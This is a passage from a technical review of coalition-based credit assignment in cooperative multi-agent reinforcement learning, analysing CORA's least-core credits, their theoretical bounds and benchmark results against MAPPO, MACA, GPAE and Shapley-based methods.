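Searching for the coalitions that matter may work better. Harris and colleagues solve the problem with a few coalitions, look for one whose shortfall under that solution is too large, add its constraint and solve again. When a language model did the searching, their method needed about a tenth as many model calls as the alternatives. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) adjusts the division repeatedly as it samples coalitions, instead of solving one large problem. Either method would probably find the promising pair, because its shortfall of 9 is large, but CORA would have to run the search at every time step.

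The least core is better suited to sampling than the nucleolus. Yan and Procaccia prove that even approximating the nucleolus can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of players.

### Bounds on repeating a coalition's actions

Theorems 6, 7 and 8 concern the policy update. They give lower bounds on the change in the log-probability of a coalition's sampled actions, which is

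Σ [ log πᵢ,new(aᵢ | oᵢ) − log πᵢ,old(aᵢ | oᵢ) ],

summed over the agents in the coalition. A change of +0.01 means that the members are about 1 per cent more likely to repeat those actions together.

In Theorem 6, the leading part of the bound is

η × (v(C) − ε),

where η is the learning rate, v(C) is the coalitional advantage and ε is the slack. The remaining terms become negligible as the learning rate shrinks. The reasoning is short. If each agent's log-probability changes by η times its credit, the coalition's changes by η times its total credit, and the core constraints keep that total from falling below v(C) − ε.

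For the promising pair, v(C) is 5 and the least slack is 10/3, so the leading term is 5/3 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two agents would become about 1.7 per cent more likely to repeat their actions together. CORA is designed to produce this increase after a poor joint action. With a penalty weight of 1, the slack is 6 and the leading term is −1 times the learning rate, so the theorem no longer guarantees any increase.

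### Credits that ignore what teammates did

Theorem 6 assumes that the credits are "compatible" with the policies, which implies that an agent's credit depends only on its own observation and action. CORA also requires the credits to add up to the team's advantage. Under both conditions, the team's advantage is a sum of separate terms, one per agent, so no agent's best action depends on what the others do.

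The matching game, where two agents earn 10 if they choose the same letter and nothing otherwise, shows the conflict. If both toss a coin between X and Y, V is 5, so a match has an advantage of +5 and a mismatch −5. Let f be agent 1's credit for each letter and g be agent 2's. Compatible credits that add up correctly would have to satisfy

f(X) + g(X) = 5 and f(Y) + g(Y) = 5,

f(X) + g(Y) = −5 and f(Y) + g(X) = −5.

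Adding the first two equations gives a total of 10 for the four credits, but adding the last two gives −10, so no credits satisfy all the equations.

If the team's advantage is a sum of individual advantages, coalitions add nothing, because a coalition's advantage is the sum of its members' and the only division in the core gives each agent its own advantage, with no slack. The three-agent example doesn't meet this condition. Agents 2 and 3 are worth −2 each, so as a pair they would have to be worth −4, but they are worth +5. The 5/3 therefore comes from applying Theorem 6 to a case that violates its assumptions.

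Ji and colleagues respond by replacing the actual credits with projected credits, which are the closest compatible ones. If a policy has a free parameter for each action, an agent's projected credit is its credit averaged over what its teammates might do, minus the agent's overall average credit. This describes fairly well what a separate policy can learn from the credits. But the projected credits may not satisfy the core constraints, which the bound relies on.

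They fail in the matching game. CORA gives each agent +2.5 after a match and −2.5 after a mismatch. When agent 1 chooses X, its teammate matches it half the time, so its projected credit is zero. The same is true of every other action, so the average update doesn't change the policies. When both agents choose X, the pair's coalitional advantage is +5, but its projected credits add up to 0. The original credits have no slack after a match, so using their slack in Theorem 6 would give a leading term of 5.

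The bound holds if the slack is measured again after projection. The slack for this pair is then 5, and the leading term is 5 − 5 = 0. However, the guarantee no longer comes from the core, because CORA's solver minimised the slack of a different set of credits.

### Updates that depend on teammates' actions

Theorem 8 avoids the conflict by letting the credits, and therefore the update, depend on the whole joint action. In the matching game, agent 1 should raise the probability of X if its teammate chose X, and of Y if its teammate chose Y. A central controller could store both changes because it picks the two actions together. An agent with a separate policy can't see what its teammate is about to choose, so it has only one probability for X in a given situation. It has to combine the two changes, which cancel in this game.

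The bound is also much weaker. For a pair in a team of three, its leading term is

η × (v(C) − 3ε).

One ε covers the allowed shortfall in the pair's credits. The other two arise because each agent's action probabilities must sum to one. Raising one action's probability lowers the others', so an agent's credit matters only relative to its average credit over the actions it could have taken, with its teammates' actions held fixed. If the slack is ε throughout, the core constraints allow that average to be as high as ε for each member of the pair.

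For the promising pair, this gives 5 − 3 × 10/3 = −5. Because this lower bound is negative, the pair could become more likely to repeat its actions, less likely, or neither. The theorem guarantees an increase only when a pair's advantage is more than three times the slack, and here it is 1.5 times. Slack is typically large in the situation CORA was designed for, where a subgroup did well but the joint action did badly, because the credits must add up to a low total while the subgroup's constraint requires a high one.

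### No bound on the team's return

Theorems 6, 7 and 8 concern how likely a coalition is to repeat the actions it just took, and Theorem 11 concerns how well sampled constraints approximate the full set. None of these theorems bounds the team's return. Raising the probability of a good combination of actions can still lead the team away from a better one, as the least-core credits did in one of the three-agent button games. Kuba and colleagues' trust-region theorem does cover the return, but CORA has no equivalent guarantee.

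An early version of the CORA paper included a theorem that the credits lead agents to choose actions that increase the team's value. The proof relies on the credits adding up to the team's advantage. If one agent's credit rises by 1 and the others stay the same, the total also rises by 1, and the proof concludes from this that agents who increase their own credit also increase the team's value. But an agent can't raise its own credit while the others stay fixed, because changing its action changes the joint action, and the solver then divides a different total among all the agents. The proof also never uses the core constraints, so it would apply equally to a rule that gave the whole advantage to an agent that had done nothing.

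## Whether coalition credit changes what agents learn

An agent with its own policy can't match its action to what its teammates choose at the same moment. Over many samples, its learning therefore depends on the average credit each of its actions receives. Two allocation rules can assign very different credits in every round, yet agents will learn the same thing from both if these averages are the same.

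Take the nearly solved climbing game, in which each player chooses X 90 per cent of the time and Y otherwise. The row player's credit for X depends on the rule and on what the column player does:

| Row player's credit for X | Column plays X (90%) | Column plays Y (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | 7.42 | −33.58 | 3.32 |
| Counterfactual credit | 4.10 | −3.70 | 3.32 |
| Shapley value | 3.71 | −0.19 | 3.32 |
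| Coalitional advantage of the row player alone | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Ji and colleagues object that a shared signal may give "misleading policy-update directions". It does so when the column player tries Y, but it also gives X too much credit in the nine rounds out of ten when both players choose X, and the two errors cancel.

### Why the averages agree

The proof needs two facts about coalitional advantages. Fix agent i's action and let its teammates draw theirs from their current policies.

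If a coalition includes agent i, its coalitional advantage averages to v({i}), the coalitional advantage of agent i alone. This is because averaging over the other members' actions, on top of the outsiders', leaves only agent i's action fixed. If a coalition doesn't include agent i, its coalitional advantage averages to zero whatever agent i does. A marginal contribution subtracts the second kind of value from the first, so

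E[ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) | aᵢ ] = v({i}) − 0 = v({i}).

COMA's credit is agent i's marginal contribution to all its teammates. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index each average agent i's marginal contributions to every coalition, with fixed weights that add up to one. The shared advantage is the value of the whole team, which includes agent i. All four therefore give the same expected update.

The argument covers any rule that credits an agent with a weighted sum of the coalitional advantages, where the weights are fixed. Agent i's average credit is then v({i}) times the sum of the weights on coalitions that include i. Splitting the team's advantage equally among three agents gives agent i an average credit of a third of v({i}), which has the same effect as a smaller learning rate. The half-equal, half-Shapley mixture that Ding and colleagues use would give two-thirds of v({i}) if applied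 to coalitional advantages. Linear rules like these can change the noise and the size of the step, but not its average direction.

The proof assumes an exact critic, agents that draw their actions independently, and outsiders that follow their current policies. Not every version of coalition credit meets the last assumption. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends the Shapley value as a learning signal, but defines a coalition's value as the return when a default replaces everyone else. Suppose each warehouse robot takes the main aisle 52 per cent of the time, and the default is this most probable choice. Given how the others behave, a robot does better in the main aisle by 0.11 parcels, but the Shapley value computed from the default is 0.79 higher for the side aisle. A default can therefore reverse the direction of learning, because it treats outsiders as always taking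 the main aisle when they do so only 52 per cent of the time.

### Less noise

An agent's marginal contribution to a coalition equals its COMA credit averaged over the possible actions of the agents outside the coalition. Averaging can't increase variance, so with an exact critic the Shapley value never has higher variance than COMA's credit. For a warehouse robot that chooses between two actions with equal probability, the variance of a single-sample update drops from 0.70 with COMA's credit to 0.13 with the Shapley value.

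The noise from teammates falls to zero when the credit is v({i}), because the robot gets +0.125 for the main aisle and −0.125 for the side aisle wherever the others go. Either credit moves its policy by the same amount in the same direction, so there is no need to value pairs and larger groups if the only aim is to remove that noise.

*Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes this route. It objects that COMA's credit is only a sample, taken at whatever joint action the teammates chose, and it trains a local critic for each agent to provide a less noisy advantage. Kuba and colleagues, in their paper on variance, give nearly the opposite account, in which COMA's baseline reduces the noise from other agents but leaves the noise from the agent's own exploration. Both accounts seem partly right in the robot example. Counterfactual credit removes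 whatever part of the result the teammates determine by themselves, but robot A's credit for the main aisle still ranges from −1 to +3 depending on where B and C are.

Kuba and colleagues propose the baseline that minimises the variance of the update, which again leaves the expected update unchanged. They report that it stabilised training and improved results for both COMA and a multi-agent form of PPO. So noise matters in practice, even when every method's updates have the same average direction.

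Noise can also affect where the agents end up. The equality holds for one update from a given set of policies, but two teams that start with the same policies will have different ones after a few noisy updates. If rewards are positive and there is no baseline, an agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tried first, whereas a baseline above the usual reward makes it less likely to repeat most actions, so it keeps trying others. Zhao and Xie justify their baselines partly for this reason, arguing that these baselines tend to be higher than the minimum-variance one.

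### How MACA keeps the average

Zhao and Xie's method, multi-level advantage credit assignment (MACA), brings groups into the credit without changing the expected update. It computes three baselines for each agent. Each is the value the critic expects when certain agents redraw their actions and the rest keep theirs:

- the agent alone, as in COMA;
- the whole team, as in MAPPO;
- the agent together with the teammates most closely correlated with it.

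MACA chooses that last group using attention, a neural-network mechanism that calculates how relevant each input is to each of the others. The network takes in every agent's observations, and the group includes the agent itself and any teammate whose attention weight reaches a set threshold. MACA then subtracts a weighted average of the three baselines from Q.

Suppose robots A and B are in the main aisle, C is in the side aisle, and the network groups A with B. The team moved 16 parcels. For robot A, the baselines are 17 if only A tosses its coin again, 16.125 if all three robots do, and 16 if A and B do. Weighted equally, these average 16.375, so A's credit is 16 − 16.375 = −0.375.

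Each of these baselines redraws agent i's action, so none depends on the action the agent took. The group and the weights don't depend on it either, because MACA computes them from observations. In terms of coalitions, the credit is the team's advantage minus a weighted sum of the coalitional advantages of the agents that kept their actions. The team's advantage averages to v({i}) and the weighted sum averages to zero. Zhao and Xie use this to carry over the convergence proof from Foerster and colleagues.

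Policy updates use only the value of the advantage, so no gradient reaches the weights, which makes them harder to train than the rest. MACA adjusts the weights with an evolutionary search, favouring those that led to policy updates with larger reward gains.

The averages also have to be exact. Feeding average actions into a neural network doesn't generally produce the average of its outputs, but a linear layer does preserve averages, so Zhao and Xie put the actions through a single linear layer. As they describe it, this layer adds a term for each agent and has no terms for combinations of actions. Such a critic would treat three robots' joint contribution to lifting a fridge as the sum of three separate contributions, which is an odd limitation for a method motivated by that example. However, a version with a more flexible layer did no better.

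MACA won more StarCraft battles than the methods it was compared with, but a different expected update direction can't explain this, at least with an exact critic. The same reasoning applies to COMA's very poor scores in those tests. MAPPO has the same expected update and did far better, so COMA's critic or the noise in its updates is a more likely cause than relative overgeneralisation, a possible explanation that Zhao and Xie repeat from the SHAQ paper.

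### The least core can change direction

The least core isn't a linear rule. With two agents, the formula depends on whether their actions do better together than separately:

D = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}).

If D is negative, the core is empty, and each agent gets its own advantage plus half of D, which is its Shapley value. If D is positive, the core is non-empty, and CORA picks the most even division in it because it doesn't allow slack below zero. The formula used depends on the whole joint action, including agent i's part, and the average credit no longer has to equal v({i}).

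The following calculations use these definitions with an exact critic and a small penalty weight on uneven credits, such as the 0.01 in the latest version of CORA. With two agents, this weight leaves the slack at its minimum as long as their individual advantages differ by less than 50.

In the first game, two agents choose a or b, each with a probability of 50 per cent. The payoffs are 12 for (a, a), −14 for (a, b), −2 for (b, a) and 4 for (b, b), so V is zero. Agent 1's credits are:

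| Joint action | Team's advantage | Shapley credit | Core credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| (a, b) | −14 | −5 | −5 |
| (b, a) | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| (b, b) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Average when agent 1 plays a | | −1 | +0.5 |
| Average when agent 1 plays b | | +1 | −0.5 |

The shared advantage, COMA and the Shapley value all push agent 1 towards b. CORA pushes it towards a, its part in the best joint action. The difference arises entirely because CORA evens out the agents' credits when their actions work well together. After (a, a), the Shapley value gives the agents 3 and 9, whereas CORA gives them 6 each.

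The same mechanism can push the wrong way. Now let the payoffs be 3, −13, −6 and 28, in the same order, with both agents playing a 80 per cent of the time. V is again zero. Agent 1's exact average credits are −0.2 for a and 0.8 for b, so the ordinary update moves it towards b and the payoff of 28. Its core credits are 1.5, −4.2, −3.2 and 14, which average

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−4.2) = 0.36 for a, and

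0.8 × (−3.2) + 0.2 × 14 = 0.24 for b.

CORA therefore moves agent 1 towards a, away from the best outcome.

In both games, agent 1 ends up following agent 2. Agent 2's exact credits favour a by 10 in the first game and 6 in the second, while agent 1's favour b by only 2 and 1. Evening out the credits mixes some of agent 2's strong preference into agent 1's weak one. This helps if the agent with the stronger preference is moving toward the best joint action, and hurts otherwise.

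But with small updates and exact credits, both rules lead to (a, a) in both games, and core credit only gets agent 1 there sooner. That outcome is the best one in the first game and a poor one in the second. Agent 1's exact advantage also switches to favouring action a once agent 2 plays a often enough. In the first game, this happens when agent 2 plays a more than 56 per cent of the time, and agent 2 is moving that way quickly. In the second, the threshold is 82 per cent, just above where agent 2 starts.

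More generally, when two agents have two actions each and the exact update pushes both towards actions with a positive D, core credit never reverses either push, because each agent keeps at least half of its own preference and its teammate's preference points the same way. CORA therefore can't redirect two agents that are heading for a poor joint action of this kind. It can reverse a push only when the agents are heading for actions that fit together badly, and the ordinary update often corrects that by itself as their policies change.

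### Three robots

With two agents, the reversals depend on the rule that slack can't be negative. Without that rule, the least core would also split a positive D equally, so its credits would always equal the Shapley values. This isn't true of larger teams, as the warehouse robots show.

When all three robots independently choose either aisle with equal probability, the exact credit is +0.125 for the main aisle and −0.125 for the side aisle. Under CORA, robot A's credit for the main aisle is −0.375 if both of the others are there too, −0.4375 if one is and +0.625 if neither is. These cases have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the average is −0.156. The side aisle averages +0.156. CORA therefore pushes every robot towards the side aisle, while the ordinary update would push it towards the main one. If all three raised their probability of choosing the main aisle from 50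 to 52 per cent, the expected total would rise from 16.125 to 16.136 parcels. At 48 per cent, it would fall to 16.106.

The loss is tiny, but it goes against joint value. Allowing negative slack doesn't fix this, because the main aisle's average credit would be −0.0625, which still has the wrong sign. This happens because the allocation protects promising pairs. When A and B are in the main aisle and C is in the side aisle, the two best pairs both include C. Satisfying their constraints gives C +0.75, twice its Shapley value, and the extra credit is taken from A and B.

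*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* prefers the Shapley value to the core because it always exists and changes continuously with the coalition values. CORA's relaxed and regularised credits also have both properties. A stronger reason to prefer the Shapley value is that it's linear, so its average credit points in the direction that raises joint value fastest from the current policies. Following that direction can still lead to a poor equilibrium.

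### The climbing game under core credit

The climbing game is where a change of direction would be most useful, since the exact averages lead both players away from the best joint action. Suppose they choose uniformly at random:

| Average credit | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player, exact | −2.89 | −2.22 | 5.11 |
| Row player, core | −2.89 | −1.80 | 4.48 |
| Column player, exact | −2.89 | −4.22 | 7.11 |
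| Column player, core | −2.69 | −3.46 | 6.35 |

Core credit narrows the gaps a little, but both players still move towards Z, the safe action. After (X, X), CORA gives each player +7.22. But the row player gets −12.61 for X when the column player plays Y, and −3.28 when it plays Z, so its average credit for X stays negative. CORA's constraint for a single agent doesn't help, because that agent's coalitional advantage is the same misleading average as before.

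Ji and colleagues' case for coalition credit is therefore strongest for individual samples, and it doesn't imply that agents learn better joint behaviour on average. Rules with fixed weights all give the same expected update direction. CORA can change that direction, for better or worse, but not by enough in the standard test of relative overgeneralisation.

### Learned critics, small batches and clipping

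Real training uses approximate critics and finite samples, and small batches favour coalition credit. In the nearly solved climbing game, if the row player plays X for ten rounds and the column player slips at least twice, the shared credits for X add up to a negative number. This happens in 26 per cent of such batches. With a hundred rounds, the chance of a negative total falls to about 0.5 per cent. CORA's credits equal the Shapley values here, 3.71 when the column player doesn't slip and −0.19 when it does, so their total is almost never negative. Coalition credit could therefore help agents that learn from small batches, even though the expected update is the same.

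How much a learned critic weakens the equality depends on the credit rule. If the team's result comes from real rewards, errors in the baselines of COMA or MACA still cancel on average, because even an inaccurate baseline doesn't depend on the agent's action. The Shapley value is less protected from critic errors. With two agents, half of each credit is v({i}), which comes directly from the critic, so any error in how the critic ranks the agent's actions enters the expected update. The same is true of a method that uses v({i}) alone. Using v({i}) reduces noise from teammates but makes the update depend more on the critic.

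CORA estimates the whole team's advantage with generalised advantage estimation, which combines the rewards that followed the action with the critic's predictions. For smaller coalitions, it instead uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Taking the minimum is nonlinear, so it could change the direction of learning even under the Shapley value.

Chance rewards cause a further problem. In a simple example, two agents' actions don't interact. Agent 1's actions are worth +4 and −4 to the team, agent 2's are worth +1 and −1, and each agent chooses either action equally often. Chance also adds 6 to the team's reward or subtracts 6 from it in every round. Shapley credits still average ±4 and ±1 because the good and bad luck cancel, but core credits average only ±3 and ±0.75. CORA evens out the credits after good luck but not after bad luck, as though the luck were an interaction between the agents.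 The average core credits here are a quarter smaller but still favor the same actions. In a task with real interactions, it would be hard to tell how much of a core credit reflects teamwork rather than luck.

Sampling coalitions has a milder effect. If the sample misses every constraint that matters, the penalty on uneven credits leaves each agent with the team's shared advantage divided by the number of agents. CORA with very few coalitions would therefore behave much like MAPPO with a smaller learning rate.

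Even for linear rules, clipping can make two rules with the same average credit produce different updates from the same batch. PPO usually makes several passes over each batch. At the first step, no probability has changed yet, so clipping has no effect and only the average credit matters. Later, once a probability has passed its clipping limit, PPO ignores samples that would move it further and keeps those that would move it back. Suppose a robot's probability of taking the main aisle rises from 50 per cent to just over 60 per cent, the limit with 20 per cent clipping. Under the shared advantage, PPO ignores the main-aisle samples with an advantage of +1.875 but keeps those with −0.125 or −1.125, which lower the probability. With v({i}), every main-aisle sample has a credit of +0.125, so PPO ignores them all.

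## What the experiments with coalition credit found

With exact values, most ways of crediting coalitions don't change the average update, and CORA changes it only modestly. Benchmark experiments use learned critics and finite batches, so coalition credit could help more there. But a higher score is evidence for the credit rule only if the methods compared are otherwise the same, and most of the studies below changed several things at once.

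### CORA against MAPPO and HAPPO

Ji and colleagues first tested CORA on random reward tables. At each of ten steps, the agents' combined actions select a table entry between −10 and 20, which they receive as their reward. The agents observe only which step they are on, so an episode is ten separate matrix games. A harder version fills the table with values between −10 and 0 and adds 5, 10 or 15 peaks, one of them higher than the rest. An agent that leaves a peak alone usually incurs a penalty, as in the climbing game. In both versions, CORA learned faster and reached higher returns than the other methods.

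In the next test, two agents each pick a number between −5 and 5. The two numbers give a point on a hilly landscape, and the reward is the height there. The hills are between 5 and 10 high. The narrow ones are hard to find because, two units from the centre of the narrowest hill, the reward is less than 2 per cent of its peak. CORA reached the highest point, and Optimistic MAPPO did better than MAPPO and HAPPO.

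The remaining tasks were more realistic. Three came from VMAS, a robot simulator, including one in which two robots meet in a narrow corridor and one has to let the other pass. Five came from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls some of the joints of a simulated body. CORA did best on four of these five, with teams of two, three, four and six agents. HAPPO did slightly better on the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah split between two agents with three joints each. A later version of the paper adds five StarCraft maps and three football tasks, and CORA did better than MAPPO and HAPPO on nearly all of them.

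Ji and colleagues ran most configurations five times, which gives only a rough comparison on tasks with several peaks, where a run tends to end on one peak or another. If two methods each had a 50% chance of finding the best peak, their counts out of five would still differ by two or more about a third of the time. But luck is unlikely to explain a lead that recurs on so many tasks.

The cause of CORA's lead is less clear. Ji and colleagues discuss comparisons with MAPPO, HAPPO and Optimistic MAPPO, none of which assigns values to coalitions. To show that the core matters, they would need to compare CORA with a version that uses the same critics and coalitional advantages but divides the credit by Shapley value. Several of the tasks, including the hill game, the narrow corridor and two of the MuJoCo tasks, have only two agents, so success on them can't show that intermediate groups are useful.

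### How different were the credits?

CORA's penalty on uneven credits makes the early results harder to interpret. With the formula as printed in the early version, where the penalty has a weight of 1, two agents' credits can't differ by more than 0.5. If they differ by d, moving a small amount t from the agent with more credit to the other raises the slack by at most t and lowers the penalty by about 2dt, so the solver keeps evening out the credits as long as d is above 0.5.

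In the button game, agent 1 pressed correctly and agent 2 spoiled the attempt. The least core gives them 2.5 and −7.5, but this formula gives them −2.25 and −2.75, so agent 1, which the method should protect, is penalized almost as much as its teammate. In the hill game, where rewards can reach 10, the formula would often give each agent close to half of the team's advantage.

The early version lists no other weight among its training settings. If the experiments used the printed formula without rescaling the advantages, CORA's lead on the two-agent tasks probably had little to do with the core. But many PPO programs rescale advantages, and a difference of 0.5 can matter when the advantages are on a smaller scale. The later version's weight of 0.01 allows much larger differences.

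Ji and colleagues also tested CORA without the penalty. It still beat the other methods in the two-agent hill game, where the researchers suspect the penalty limits exploration. In a five-agent version of the game, the penalty often improved results. Neither finding shows whether CORA's benefit comes from protecting promising coalitions or from some other part of the algorithm.

The experiment that varied the number of sampled coalitions also used the five-agent game, and sampling 10 of the 30 gave competitive results. This could mean that a small sample preserves the important constraints, or that the constraints have little effect on learning. A run with no coalitions, in which every agent would get a fifth of the team's advantage, would help distinguish these explanations. MAPPO is close to this control, but its credits are five times as large. The paper lists one actor learning rate for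 each type of task, so the difference in credit size could change how far each update moves the policies unless the code rescales the credits.

In the main experiments of the early version, CORA used every coalition, so those experiments didn't test sampling. The seven-agent test on random problems did use sampled coalitions, but it involved no agent training.

### Nucleolus Q-learning

Li and colleagues apply coalition credit to Q-learning instead of policy gradients. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own actions, and another network estimates the value of any coalition's actions. During training, the algorithm finds the coalition whose members' values fall furthest short of the coalition's estimated value. It then adds a weighted version of that shortfall to the target for the agents' values. Because the rule uses only the largest shortfall, it is closer to the least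 core than to the full nucleolus.

Oddly, the printed algorithm also never raises the weight it puts on coalitions. After each round of training, it lowers the weight by an amount proportional to the largest shortfall, which can't be negative because the empty coalition always has a shortfall of zero. If the code does the same, the weight keeps falling while some coalitions still have a shortfall.

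Li and colleagues tested the method on six StarCraft maps against four others. VDN adds up separate values for the agents, QMIX combines them in a more flexible way, OW-QMIX is a weighted form of QMIX, and SHAQ uses the Shapley value. These are the approximate final win rates that Li and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Map | Nucleolus | VDN | QMIX | OW-QMIX | SHAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | near 100 | 85 | 80 | near 100 | 45 |
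| 2c vs 64zg | near 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| 3s vs 5z | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 | at most 60 |
| 5m vs 6m | near 100 | at most 40 | near 100 | at most 40 | 70 |
| 8m vs 9m | 80 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Corridor | over 90 | 80 | at most 20 | at most 20 | at most 20 |

The nucleolus method came first or close to first on every map, and no other method was as consistent. It beat the next-best method by a large margin only on 8m vs 9m, where eight marines fight nine. On Corridor, VDN learned fastest but finished about ten points behind the nucleolus method.

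Li and colleagues attribute the gains on 5m vs 6m, 8m vs 9m and Corridor to small, dispersed groups, which they say a heavily outnumbered team needs. But in the first two, the enemy has only one extra marine. VDN, which cannot represent the joint value of a group, was the runner-up on both 8m vs 9m and Corridor. If these maps required small coalitions, VDN should have done worse.

The results don't show that the nucleolus is better than the Shapley value. SHAQ, which is based on the Shapley value, did poorly, but it also uses different networks and a different learning rule. Li and colleagues didn't test their method without the shortfall term, so the gains could come from the extra networks or from tuning.

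Predator-Prey should be a better test of small coalitions. Eight predators chase four prey, and at least two predators must work together to catch one, so the team does well to split into small groups. The nucleolus method learned quickly, but its results varied more between runs. QMIX had the best final result, taking about 25 turns to catch the prey.

Li and colleagues show pictures of play from three StarCraft maps, with groups of units marked, as evidence that coalitions formed. On 3s vs 5z, one unit draws the enemy's fire while the other two attack. But VDN also won nearly every battle on that map, so its agents may well have learned a similar tactic. Showing that nucleolus credit produces coalitions would require defining a coalition in advance, such as units attacking the same target, and counting how often each method's agents form one.

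### MACA with its groups removed

Zhao and Xie ran a better-controlled comparison. They implemented MACA and the competing methods in the same PPO framework and tried to change only the advantage, although MACA also has a larger, attention-based critic. They trained each method five times on every task. The tests included five maps from the original StarCraft benchmark and six tasks from its successor, SMACv2, which randomises the units and starting positions so that agents can't rely on a memorised opening.

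On most of the older maps, MACA had little room to improve. With 25 marines a side, for example, it won 99.3 per cent of battles and MAPPO won 99.5 per cent. MACA had a clear lead with five marines against six, where it won 87.0 per cent and the best rival, an independent form of PPO, won 78.0 per cent. On all six SMACv2 tasks, it beat the best rival by 17 to 35 percentage points. The largest gap was in battles between two Terran armies of ten units, where MACA won 75.0 per cent and MAPPO won 40.0 per cent.

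Zhao and Xie also removed MACA's three baselines (agent, correlated group and team) in turn on two tasks. The table gives the percentage of battles won:

| Baselines used | Five marines against six | Protoss, ten a side |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, group and team | 87.0 | 75.8 |
| Agent and team | 75.0 | 52.5 |
| Group and team | 78.1 | 61.9 |
| Agent and group | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Team only | 79.2 | 55.8 |
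| Group only | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| Agent only | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| MAPPO with its usual critic | 75.2 | 53.0 |

The version with only the team baseline is MAPPO with MACA's critic. It beat ordinary MAPPO by 4 points on the first task and 3 on the second, so the new critic explains only a small part of MACA's lead. Removing the group baseline from the full method lowered performance by 12 points on the first task and 23 on the second. This drop is the strongest evidence in these experiments that information about intermediate groups can help agents learn.

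However, group contributions don't easily explain this pattern. Adding the group baseline to the team baseline lowers the win rate from 79.2 to 78.1 per cent on the first task and raises it from 55.8 to 61.9 per cent on the second. The second difference is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 15 points for the team-only version. Adding the group baseline to the agent baseline raises the win rate from 0.9 to 70.0 per cent on the first task and from 0.3 to 65.0 per cent on the second. But adding the team baseline instead helps about as much (75.0 and 52.5 per cent), so the gain isn't specific to groups.

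With an exact critic, all these combinations have the same expected update, so their different results must come from noise, errors in the critic or the way early updates affect exploration. A useful control would replace the correlated teammates with a random group of the same size. If that version did as well, the benefit would come from having a third baseline, not from finding the right teammates. Zhao and Xie show one battle in which two marines standing together received high attention weights, but a single example can't establish that finding the right teammates produces the benefit.

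MACA's lead mostly disappeared on three simpler tasks from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, where agents move around a small two-dimensional space. MACA had the best return on one task (−61.95, compared with −67.01 for the next-best method) and roughly matched the top methods on the other two.

### Accurate individual credit

The agent-only version of MACA is essentially COMA with a better critic, and it lost almost every battle. The team-only version uses the same critic architecture and won most of its battles on both tasks, so the critic architecture can't be the cause of COMA's failure.

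Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, suggest another cause. COMA relies on a one-step estimate of value, so errors in the critic feed directly into the credit. MAPPO's generalised advantage estimation uses rewards from many later steps as well. Their own method, GPAE, combines this with COMA's counterfactual question. It adds up terms of the form

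δᵢ = r + γ Eᵢ(next step) − Eᵢ(this step),

giving less weight to later steps. Here r is the team reward, γ is the discount on future rewards, and Eᵢ is the expected value when agent i redraws its action and everyone else keeps theirs. GPAE therefore gives each agent its own credit without considering any larger coalition.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a battle with three allied marines. They made one marine stop, with a probability of 5 per cent, instead of doing what it should. They then measured the credit gap, which is the average advantage of the other two marines minus the advantage of the one that stopped. A larger gap means that the training signal blames the right agent more clearly. The policy update was the same PPO-style update in every case:

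| Advantage estimate | Credit gap | Battles won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | 0.00 | 54 |
| Difference advantage estimation | 0.01 | 57 |
| COMA | 0.02 | 41 |
| GPAE | 0.05 | 60 |
| GPAE with reused data | 0.13 | 63 |

This test is close to the problem that Ji and colleagues want coalition credit to solve, in which a shared advantage penalizes the whole team for one agent's odd action. GPAE's win rate was 6 points higher than the shared advantage's, although GPAE doesn't estimate a value for any pair of agents. COMA identified the marine at fault more clearly than the shared advantage did, yet its win rate was 13 points lower. In this test, at least, a better estimate of the team's future reward mattered more than dividing the credit correctly.

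The last row is less clear. Reusing data from earlier policies raised the credit gap from 0.05 to 0.13, but it also gave the agents more to learn from, so we can't attribute all of the extra 3 points to better credit. Kim and colleagues also report gains on larger benchmarks. Since GPAE evaluates only one agent at a time, it would be a natural comparison for CORA. If GPAE did equally well with the same critic, there would be little reason to evaluate coalitions as CORA does.

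### Shapley credit as a supplement

Ding and colleagues tested their history-enhanced Shapley method on 21 tasks, with five runs each. Three were particle tasks, nine came from Multi-Agent MuJoCo and nine involved manipulation with two robot hands. They report that their method had the best results on all 21. They compared it with methods including MAPPO, HAPPO and HASAC, a method that learns from stored experience and encourages varied actions.

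The new method builds on HASAC, so its lead over MAPPO and HAPPO could partly come from HASAC's more efficient use of data. The fairest comparison is therefore with HASAC itself. The Shapley part adds a second term to each policy update, which makes actions from stored experience more likely in proportion to the agent's estimated Shapley credit.

Ding and colleagues ran two ablations on three of the tasks. In the first, they kept the second term but replaced each agent's Shapley credit with the value of the whole team, and performance dropped considerably. This ablation tests the credit rule more directly than a comparison of two complete algorithms, because the agents still learn from the same kind of stored experience.

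One weakness of this comparison is that replacing Shapley credits with the full team value makes the second term several times stronger as well as less specific to each agent. Shapley credits add up to the value being divided, so with six agents the average credit is a sixth of that value. Ding and colleagues could have separated the effects of strength and specificity by also testing an equal share of the team's value.

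In the second ablation, agents that learned from Shapley credit alone did worse than agents trained with the full method. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating contributions when the agents' actions depend strongly on each other. Similarly, in MACA's results, credit based only on the individual agent failed by itself but helped when combined with the other baselines. Estimated contributions seem to work better as an addition to the team signal than as a replacement for it.

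### Computation, tuning and team size

These studies compare methods after the same number of steps in the simulated environment, so the comparison ignores differences in computation per step. This makes little difference for MACA. On the map with five marines against six, its critic has about 240,000 parameters, compared with 166,000 for MAPPO, and training took 16.7 hours instead of 15.1. Running the game takes up most of that time, and it takes equally long with either method.

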